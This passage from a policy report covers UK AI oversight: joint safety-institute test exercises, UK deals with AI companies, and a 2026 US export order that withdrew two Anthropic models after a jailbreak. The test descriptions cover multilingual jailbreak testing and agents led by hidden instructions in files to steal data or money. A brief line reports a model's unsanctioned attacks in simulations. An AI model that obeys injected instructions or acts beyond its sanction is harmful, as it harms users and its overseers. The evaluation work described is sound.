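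The network's first exercise was mainly a rehearsal. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes weekly meetings at which the teams compared their settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. They found that small differences in method could change the results greatly, a serious problem if governments want to rely on each other's findings.

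The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the language checked them.

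Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The averages did not show that in Malay, Telugu and several other languages, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. A British team testing only in English would have missed this. But most results came from a single run, and few people checked each language.

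The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to send information to someone whose name several people shared.

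The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23 per cent, compared with best results of about 99 per cent in the earlier exercise with ordinary conversations. The gap is alarming but overstates how dangerous the agents were, because a model also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not work the tools on an ambiguous one. In English, the agents failed about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks because they could not carry them out. A more capable agent might fail less often but do more damage when it did.

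AI judges were not reliable enough to replace people. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 23 per cent of tasks and the other on 28 per cent, and they were usually more lenient. In one case an agent received a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

Britain led the other part of the exercise, on hacking, and the EU and Australia also ran tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the limit on each attempt from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. It adds that stronger models might use the extra tokens better, as the institute's later work suggested. The testers also found that faults in the simulated computers had affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the failed tasks, so these faults may have caused some of the failures.

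The United States took part in the first exercise but not in the second or third.

### What the members could not agree on

Some of the reviewers' disagreements were about single tasks, such as whether an agent should unblock a website or send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Translation caused more trouble than expected because the testers had to translate parts of the simulated tools as well as the instructions. If they changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the mismatch caused the agent to fail.

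The members have agreed on many general principles, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the questions still open after their San Diego meeting in late 2025. They had not settled how much a standard report form should vary, whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm, or how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it. They also had not settled which information to share, the question that matters most for any plan to pool testing.

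By July 2026 the network had finished its first guide to good practice, and three members had published their own answers to some of the open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute recommends disclosing a test's purpose and methods but withholding dangerous details such as chemical or cyber datasets. France's institute suggests that testers with little money first ask which decision a result could change, and run a quick test before an expensive one. This is sensible advice for a small institute, although a quick test may miss an ability that takes weeks of work to bring out.

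### Could pooled testing replace national capacity?

| Body | Budget | Staff | Legal power over developers | Pre-release access | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | None | Voluntary | Frequent, often on named models |
| United States: CAISI | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Less than a third of AISI's | None of its own | Voluntary, from five developers | Halted in June 2026, apart from Kimi K3 |
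| EU: AI Office | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Documents, evaluations, restrictions, fines | Power to evaluate, with no known use yet | Cyber tests in the third joint exercise |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | Not known | None | Not known | Led two joint exercises |
| South Korea | 10–20 billion won a year (planned) | At least 30 (planned) | None | Not known | Study of model size in the third exercise |
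| Japan | Not known | About 23 (early count) | None | Not known | Repeat of part of the second exercise |

Pooling testing work would reduce competition for staff, because few people can both attack an AI system and design a sound experiment, and ten governments hiring separately will mostly take them from each other. It would also spare developers from having to set up access, answer questions and protect an unreleased model ten times over. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed that the network concentrate on work that members can do better together than separately. The multilingual test is a good example, because hardly any institute employs native speakers of Telugu, Kiswahili and Korean.

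But the joint exercises were designed to improve methods, and none assessed whether a particular model was safe to release. Doing so would require a company to give several governments early access to an unreleased model, one of its most valuable secrets, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. The assessment would also have to be quick, and a process in which reviewers in nine countries read every answer would be unlikely to match the speed of the British findings on Mythos.

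Independence is a stronger reason for duplication. If Britain had relied on CAISI for its knowledge of American models, most of the public evidence would have stopped appearing in June 2026 on another government's orders. A pooled body would face the same pressure from its most powerful member. Duplicate tests also catch mistakes, and the network's experience with faulty tools and inconsistent settings shows how easily those occur.

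Some tests are also too sensitive to share. A useful test of whether a model could attack Britain's power grid might include real weaknesses in the grid, which ministers would not want to give to nine other members. Tests on biological weapons pose the same problem because the questions themselves could help an attacker. Britain and the United States have a separate agreement to share research and testing, and two governments with long experience of exchanging secrets can share more than a network of ten. Despite that agreement, the White House asked developers to keep models from the British.

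It makes sense for a country with 30 testers to pool most of the work, because otherwise it would do a little of everything badly. Britain should pool methods, translation and routine tests of open-weight models, but keep the ability to test unreleased closed models and to use secret information. It need not repeat all its partners' tests. Rerunning a small sample, as Japan and Australia did in the second exercise, would take far less work and still show whether the results hold up. Britain can do that only if it keeps enough skilled people of its own.

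## Britain's agreements with American AI companies

The companies that let the AI Security Institute test unreleased models also want to sell their products to British ministries, and some have promised to build data centres in the country. Since February 2025 the government has signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These short documents cover both commercial plans and safety research.

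### The memoranda

Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first agreement on 13 February 2025, the day before Kyle announced the institute's new name. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about using AI to help people find government information and services online.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and uses the word "sovereign" three times. It defines sovereign AI as ensuring that Britain continues to drive critical research and takes an active part in developing the technology, which a country could do without controlling any AI models.

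The UK government's December 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* is the most specific of these agreements. It promises the institute "priority technical access" to frontier models and runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. Sir Demis Hassabis signed it for Google DeepMind, but the legal party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

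| Company | What the company offers | What the government offers | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work on online public services, support for start-ups and universities, data on how people use its models | A chance to develop tools for public services | Continued research with the institute on abilities and security risks |
| OpenAI | Help with using AI in government, possible investment in data centres | Joint work to find uses in government and places to build | Possible new programme for sharing technical information |
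| Google DeepMind | Early use of its scientific tools, a possible Gemini service for government, a version of Gemini for schools in England | Joint work on automated laboratories and scientific datasets | Priority access to models, joint research, information on signs of accelerating progress |

None of the three agreements has legal force. They set no number of models, minimum testing period or deadline for giving the institute anything, and they don't commit the government to buying anything. A fourth agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025), covers AI in telecommunications networks and involves British universities. DSIT, the department behind all four, no longer exists, so their value now depends on whether its successors and the companies still want to honour them.

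### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Donald Trump and Keir Starmer signed a broader agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the two governments intend to run joint research programmes and promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The British and American testing institutes are to work on better measurement and exchange staff.

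Most of the exports would go from the United States to Britain, because Britain has no frontier models or advanced AI chips of its own to sell. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), Michael Kratsios described the deal as the United States "exporting its world-class tech stack".

This agreement isn't binding either, and neither government has to spend money under it. It was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, which let Washington use it as a bargaining tool. In December 2025 the United States suspended it, and Kratsios said Britain had to make progress in the trade talks first. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* cites a Financial Times report that British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials.

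Work restarted tentatively in February 2026, beginning with nuclear power and a planned summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the revival was still partial in late October. The governments were still in dispute over online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent levy on large companies' revenue from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. Washington has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. In August the Burnham government said it was willing to discuss Britain's.

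An agreement on testing AI had therefore become tied to arguments about food standards and tax. The suspension does not seem to have disrupted the testers' work much, since the two institutes still assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026. But a government that wants to preserve the whole package has a reason to make concessions on rules unrelated to testing.

### What happened to the £31 billion

Ministers announced that American companies were investing more than £31 billion in British technology alongside the deal. The sums in the UK government's press release *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* total slightly more than that, but only if they include £1 billion from AI Pathfinder, a British company. Microsoft accounts for £22 billion, of which only about half was for cloud and AI infrastructure. The release gives no figure for Stargate UK, the best-known project.

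| Promise in September 2025 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nscale: Britain's largest supercomputer, at Loughton in Essex, with more than 23,000 AI chips | Microsoft has dropped out; Nscale still plans to build |
| OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia: Stargate UK, with up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later | Paused since April 2026 |
| Google: £5 billion over two years, including a data centre at Waltham Cross | Data centre open; the two years run into 2027 |
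| Nvidia: investment in British start-ups | Money reaching start-ups by June 2026 |
| CoreWeave, Salesforce, AI Pathfinder, BlackRock and Scale AI: about £4.4 billion between them | Not known |

Nscale, a British company founded in 2024, planned to open the Loughton data centre by the end of 2026 and rent computing capacity there to Microsoft. It later postponed the opening to 2027. The site was a scaffolding yard, and the town council worried about local power and water supplies. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*, grid officials told Nscale not to expect electricity until the 2030s. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal from the deal on 19 October 2026. Microsoft gave no public reason, but Nscale blamed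 an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said it was looking for other sources of power.

Stargate UK was less firm from the start. OpenAI had agreed only to "explore offtake", meaning it would consider renting the chips. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reports that when OpenAI paused the project, nobody had applied for planning permission to add data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named. The Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

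OpenAI blamed the pause of Stargate UK on energy costs and regulation, including uncertainty over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the complaint about regulation "laughable", because other European countries have similar rules. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, thought OpenAI was reducing its risks before selling shares to the public and perhaps pressing ministers for more support. The company says it may still go ahead "when the right conditions" exist, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. It has kept its plan for a large research centre in London.

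The government counts promised and completed projects together in its investment totals. In January 2026 DSIT credited its five AI Growth Zones with "generating" £28.2 billion in investment. Data centres in these zones get help with planning and power. Three months later, several sites, including Culham in Oxfordshire, had no private partner, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*. A yearly list of money spent, chips installed and megawatts connected would be a better measure.

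### American models in public services

The government already uses the companies' models. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot a Claude-powered assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant is meant first to help people find work and training and understand what support they can get. It is an agent, meant to guide people through a government process as well as answer questions. Anthropic calls it one of the first major results of the 2025 memorandum.

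Officials also use OpenAI's GPT-4o in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's replies to government consultations. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* claims that Consult does in minutes work that takes officials weeks, and that experts still make the important decisions. In Northern Ireland, teachers who tried Gemini saved an average of 10 hours a week, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*.

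The memoranda do not cover what happens to a public service if a company withdraws its model, raises its price or retires the version in use. Any protection against these changes would have to be in the contracts for each service. Some services need it much more than others. Officials could move Consult to another model fairly easily, because they can run both models on the same batch of replies and compare the results. They could also sort replies by hand for a few weeks. Replacing the model in the GOV.UK assistant would be harder, because the assistant has to lead people correctly through many steps. A new model might make different mistakes, so engineers would have to test it on all of those steps before letting the public rely on it.

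### What Britain gains

The case for these agreements is that a country without a frontier developer can gain influence by being a good customer and a useful research partner. Oliver Ilott, who then ran AI policy at DSIT, said at London Tech Week in June 2026 that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. Hazell reports that Ilott also expected spending on computing hardware to give Britain international influence.

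Britain benefits from these agreements. Its scientists get early use of Google DeepMind's tools for studying genes and forecasting weather, and the government may get data on how people use Claude across the economy. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025), Isaac and Larter of Google DeepMind describe an expanded programme of research on safety and security. According to ITPro, the company will give the institute access to its models, data and ideas, and the two will publish joint reports. Anthropic's part in the experiment on poisoned training data shows how much such a partnership can add.

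In February 2024, a year before the first memorandum, the institute was already testing models before their release, so the memoranda did not create its early access. Priority access and regular exchanges of information may have improved the existing arrangement, but that is a more modest benefit than ministers tend to suggest.

Making deployment easy also weakens Britain's bargaining position, because ministers have less to offer in return for concessions if a company can already sell to the government on generous terms. Google DeepMind's memorandum also bars the government from favouring the company in future contract competitions for having signed. That is fair to competitors, but it prevents ministers from using government work to reward companies that give testers access. Ministers could instead require every company bidding to supply a model for an important public service to let the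 institute test it.

### Can a customer test its supplier freely?

When OpenAI signed its memorandum, Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that the company was interested because regulators who depend on its tools may be more inclined to favour it when they make policy. Kirkwood makes a related criticism of the Starmer government, which critics accused of prioritising the views of large technology companies.

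The institute isn't a regulator and doesn't buy these services, but it has always been organisationally close to those who buy them. DSIT housed the institute while also negotiating the memoranda and promoting AI in public services. The July 2026 reorganisation kept AI adoption in the same department as the institute but moved the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, to another, which separated some of the buyers from the institute, apparently unintentionally.

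The conflict-of-interest clause in Google DeepMind's memorandum covers only future government purchasing, where neither side intends to do anything that could create such a conflict. It does not mention the possibility that a wish to keep a supplier or an investor happy could affect what the institute tests or publishes.

The Loughton data centre is an example of how this kind of pressure can work. While Epping Forest District Council was considering the scheme, the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the council's chief executive urging approval. Planning officers referred to his letter when they approved it. They may well have reached the same decision without the letter, and an investment minister can be expected to support such projects. But the institute may be less able to resist pressure than a council, because it is part of a government department and has no elected members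 or legal duties of its own.

The institute has published findings that are embarrassing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which offers some reassurance. It reported GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and it named Mythos 5 when it disclosed its own failed test. These findings are more reassuring than a high score for hacking, which a company can use to advertise its model's capability.

The institute reported on Anthropic's Mythos Preview about as quickly as on Kimi K3, whose developer has no comparable agreement with Britain. This is also rough evidence that the institute isn't protecting its partners, since it might otherwise have published more slowly about Anthropic. Two cases can't settle the matter, and the speed of publication doesn't show whether the institute avoided a test or toned down a sentence.

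The evidence therefore makes it less likely that the institute suppresses bad news. Dependence is more likely to affect how ministers respond to a finding than whether the institute reports it. Suppose testers found that deceptive prompts could make Claude reveal the personal details of people using the GOV.UK assistant. The institute could tell ministers at once, but they would have to decide whether to suspend a service that they had promoted and jobseekers had begun to use. That decision would be easier if officials had a replacement ready.

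### Who owns the data centre, and who can switch off the model

Britain's data centres have owners from many countries. Google owns the one at Waltham Cross. Nscale, which is developing the one at Loughton, is British, but its backers include the American companies Nvidia and Dell and Norway's Aker. At the Drax power station in northern England, the investment firm Brookfield and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund plan to invest £2.5 billion in a data centre that could open in early 2028, according to EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026).

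British law applies to all these data centres, whoever owns them. A council can refuse planning permission, and the government can influence how soon a site gets electricity. Authorities can use these powers to stop a data centre from operating, but not to ensure that a closed model keeps running there.

Stargate UK was meant to provide local computing capacity for public services and national security, according to City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. Nscale would have supplied the machines in Britain, while OpenAI kept control of its models. OpenAI could have ended the service from California, and an American order to the company would have applied equally to models running on Tyneside. Hosting in Britain would not have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing two models in June 2026 either.

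The answers differ because a building is subject to local law, while a closed model is controlled by the company that holds its weights, and that company must obey its own government.

If a model becomes unavailable, a data centre in Britain is still useful because engineers could load an open-weight model onto its machines and restore at least part of a service. That requires a willing owner and a contract that leaves capacity free. If an American cloud company has rented every chip in the building, a British owner may have no right to let a hospital use them.

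The government now has a way to deal with this in advance. On 28 October 2026 it published a Data Centre Covenant, under which "strategic" data centres can move up the queue for grid power if they pass five tests, as Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) explains. The fifth test, on security, includes providing secure compute for the NHS and other public services. Ministers have not yet settled which data centres count as strategic. They could require strategic data centres to reserve some machines for public services in an emergency and to practise switching them to an open-weight model. Developers have good reason to accept such terms because many of them lack a grid connection.

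## June 2026: two models withdrawn by a US export order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of its most advanced model. Claude Fable 5 was for general sale and had filters to stop it helping with cyber attacks. Claude Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards, and only organisations Anthropic approved could use it. Three days later the company withdrew both worldwide because the US Commerce Department had ordered it not to give foreigners access without a licence.

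Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time (10.21 p.m. in London) on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the company had disabled both models for every user by midnight (5 a.m. on Saturday in Britain). The time difference probably explains why some accounts date the shutdown to 13 June.

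| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | Any customer | Approved organisations |
| 12 June | Commerce Department's first letter | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Second letter exempts named organisations | No customers | Named American organisations |
| 30 June | Third letter ends the licence requirement | Return under way | Approved organisations |
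| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Any customer | Approved organisations, with foreign partners to follow |

The exemption of 26 June did not restore access for any British organisation. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept it on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that every organisation that regained access was American.

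On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 was back on general sale the next day. SC Media UK attributes its return to a new system for checking users' nationality, which is hard to reconcile with the letter, since it removed any need for such checks.

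Mythos 5 took longer to reach users abroad. Anthropic still limited it to approved organisations and consulted the US government about adding foreign partners. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. Its cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

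### The test before the launch

AISI had briefly tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had also tested them, and together the testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks. It also says it warned at the launch that probably no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

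Anthropic reports one result for all the testers, so its statement does not show how many of those testing hours were British or whether AISI itself thought the safeguards good enough. The result also does not rule out a narrower jailbreak that works only for certain requests. Another tester had found a jailbreak of this kind, and the US government acted on it.

### The reason Washington gave

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's head of AI policy, did so publicly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), sets out Sacks's account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Press reports identify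 the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. Other publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company said that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this small, no developer could release a new one.

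Outsiders cannot tell which description is right without seeing the demonstration. Both sides have a weak point. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that Anthropic had advertised the dangers of its Mythos-class models and then defended Fable 5 by saying that other models could do the same things. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Customers in Britain lost the models whether the order was a response to a real danger, a continuation of that fight, or some of each.

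### How export law came to cover a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that could harm national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Act, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, in the bureau's rules, covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

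New export rules normally go through public notice and comment, but an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately. The bureau uses it to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company that ignores one risks criminal and civil penalties, and Lutnick threatened Anthropic with both in his letter.

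Export law also applies to foreigners inside the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as an export to the employee's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff, including people who might have helped repair the safeguards.

The weakest part of the legal argument is the claim that using a model counts as exporting it. When a customer in Leeds asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the supplier's machines and the customer receives only the answer. The bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

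The government's best answer is that a foreign company could obtain some of the technology without the weights through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. It is hard to see why a similar possibility should make access to a model an export.

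Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which the model's answers are themselves the controlled technology. Working code for a cyber attack might qualify. But this theory supports a ban on dangerous answers much better than a ban on all foreign use, most of which has nothing to do with hacking.

In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for the technical evidence behind the order and whether it had followed the consultation process in the Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). On 23 June, Legion, a legal software company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued to overturn the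 order. The government lifted the controls a week later, before its legal theory had been tested.

### A licence requirement or a suspension?

Some accounts call the order a licence requirement and others a suspension. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic, until further notice, to "submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access to it. The company's statement that evening described a directive "to suspend all access" by foreign nationals.

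The two descriptions are consistent. The order was formally a licence requirement, but Anthropic had no licence that night, so it could comply only by cutting off every foreign user until it got one. The order did not require it to cut off Americans.

Anthropic withdrew the models in the United States too because it could not tell which users were American. A company can estimate a customer's location from an internet address, but the order also depended on citizenship and residence status. It covered a British engineer on a temporary visa in Texas as well as one in Leeds. To keep the American service running, Anthropic would have had to check the documents of a vast number of users in a few hours, and its business customers would have had to do the same for their own staff.

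An exemption for Britain alone might not have brought Fable 5 back, because Anthropic could not identify its British users any more reliably than its American ones.

### What Britain lost

British customers had Fable 5 for three days before losing it for about 18 days. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. They could not move to OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 models, because on 26 June OpenAI limited them to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

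There is little evidence of serious harm to British companies. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*, writes that firms that had started to build Fable 5 into their work probably suffered delays while they returned to older models. A few business owners complained publicly. Chandler's main source is the chief executive of Civo, a London company that sells cloud services and would gain if customers left American suppliers. Repeated orders would do more damage. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, warns that British companies building on American models would then be a step behind their competitors.

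Public services probably lost very little. A government department is unlikely to have moved an important service to Fable 5 within three days of its launch, and the order did not affect services that used older Claude models.

The loss of Mythos was potentially more serious, because defenders were using it to find flaws in their own systems. Before the order, Anthropic had given it to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health, power and water, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. From 26 June, their American counterparts could use Mythos 5 again, but they could not. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful attacks exploit basic failings, such as outdated software. A hospital can fix those without a frontier model. The two therefore regard dependence on foreign AI for cyber defence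 as a risk that is not yet immediate but will grow as the models become more capable.

It is harder to establish whether AISI had to stop any tests. The letter's definition of a foreign person includes organisations from outside the United States, so Anthropic needed a licence to let AISI use either model. Chatham House lists foreign safety institutes among those the order restricted. Cyber results for Mythos 5 were public by July, so any interruption did not prevent the institute from measuring the model. But AISI was not among the partners exempted on 26 June, even though it had helped test Fable 5 before the launch.

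### How allies responded

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House, according to a Telegraph report cited in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). A source close to Trump told the newspaper there was "zero chance" of an exemption. American officials suggested that any relaxation would probably apply worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. However, Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*. Both accounts could be true if officials raised the matter informally, but the public evidence does not show whether they did.

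G7 leaders met at Evian in France a few days after the order. Several delegations talked to Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, but they did not agree on whether the partners would be countries or companies, and nothing definite came of it at the summit. The European Commission said that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times. The British response continued after the models came back. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

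RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* is concerned more with who now decides on access to models than with the export order itself. It describes securitisation, in which a government presents something as so grave a threat that a small group may deal with it outside normal politics. Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show certain models to the government before anyone else. The threshold for which models it covers is classified, whereas the EU's powers to examine a model are set out in published law. RUSI accepts that some limits on access are reasonable, but it wants shared standards that let outsiders see the criteria and challenge a decision.

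Chatham House objects mainly to the unpredictability. It adds that blocking a finished model does not slow the development of the next one, and that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash. That loss of evidence is a strong argument for exempting testers even when customers lose access. A few dozen specialists at AISI would be much easier to vet than millions of customers, and their findings could help Washington decide whether a jailbreak was serious. The published standards RUSI wants would also give Britain some warning of what might trigger another order, but would not stop a commerce secretary from issuing one.

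### Does the order prove that Britain needs sovereign AI?

Many people in Britain thought so. Civo's chief executive called the order "the biggest wake-up call yet" and urged companies to buy British. The episode does establish part of the case. Access to a leading model ended within hours, customers had no chance to prepare, and Britain's alliance with the United States did not protect it. As Mishcon de Reya points out, a legal or political dispute inside America can cut off users elsewhere. In Woodward and Rogoyski's view, the order demonstrated a risk that had until then been theoretical.

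The withdrawal is much weaker evidence that a British model would have helped. Mishcon de Reya, which takes the problem of dependence seriously, says that no model available in Britain competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A British model could have been useful in June without matching them, but it would have needed to beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because customers could still buy those.

The June order did not cut off all the leading American models, and a company with a second American supplier was well protected against it. A weaker British model would be valuable if Washington did cut them all off at once. The order makes that easier to imagine, since nothing in the US government's legal theory limits such orders to one developer. The case for a British model therefore depends on a more extreme event than June's, and on whether cheaper protection, such as keeping an open-weight model ready,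 would be good enough.

### The comparison with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is a useful precedent. The US military runs GPS and lets anyone use it free of charge, but until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The EU paid to build its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid relying on a foreign military. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its secure government service when it left the EU. In 2018 the British government set aside £92 million to study a system of its own, but it dropped the plan two years later.

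This history supports paying for a fallback before anyone needs it. Europe built Galileo without waiting for the United States to switch off GPS. Galileo has been useful even without such a crisis, because an ordinary phone can combine both systems to get a more accurate position.

In one respect, Britain is more exposed when it relies on foreign AI than when it relies on GPS. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone below them, so the United States cannot easily deny the civilian signal to a British phone while serving an American one beside it. But the supplier of a closed model handles each request separately, so it can refuse any customer it can identify.

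A substitute for a frontier model is also harder to maintain than Galileo. A navigation satellite that worked in 2016 is still useful today, whereas newer models have overtaken the best AI models of 2024 several times. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. Even at the lower rate, a project that costs £1 billion this year would cost £8 billion a year three years from now. Galileo needs replacement satellites, but their cost isn't expected to double each time. Changing models also requires new testing, while phones switch between satellites automatically.

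### Would another order last as long?

The reversal suggests that such orders harm the United States. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A trade association representing Amazon, Apple and Google opposed the order. Lawfare argues that the loss of trust abroad will outlast the order. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even the American company Palantir advised customers to protect themselves with open-weight models.

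These costs probably helped to end the ban. The talks between Anthropic and Lutnick's department may also have helped by resolving some of the government's concerns, since Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place for the partners he exempted.

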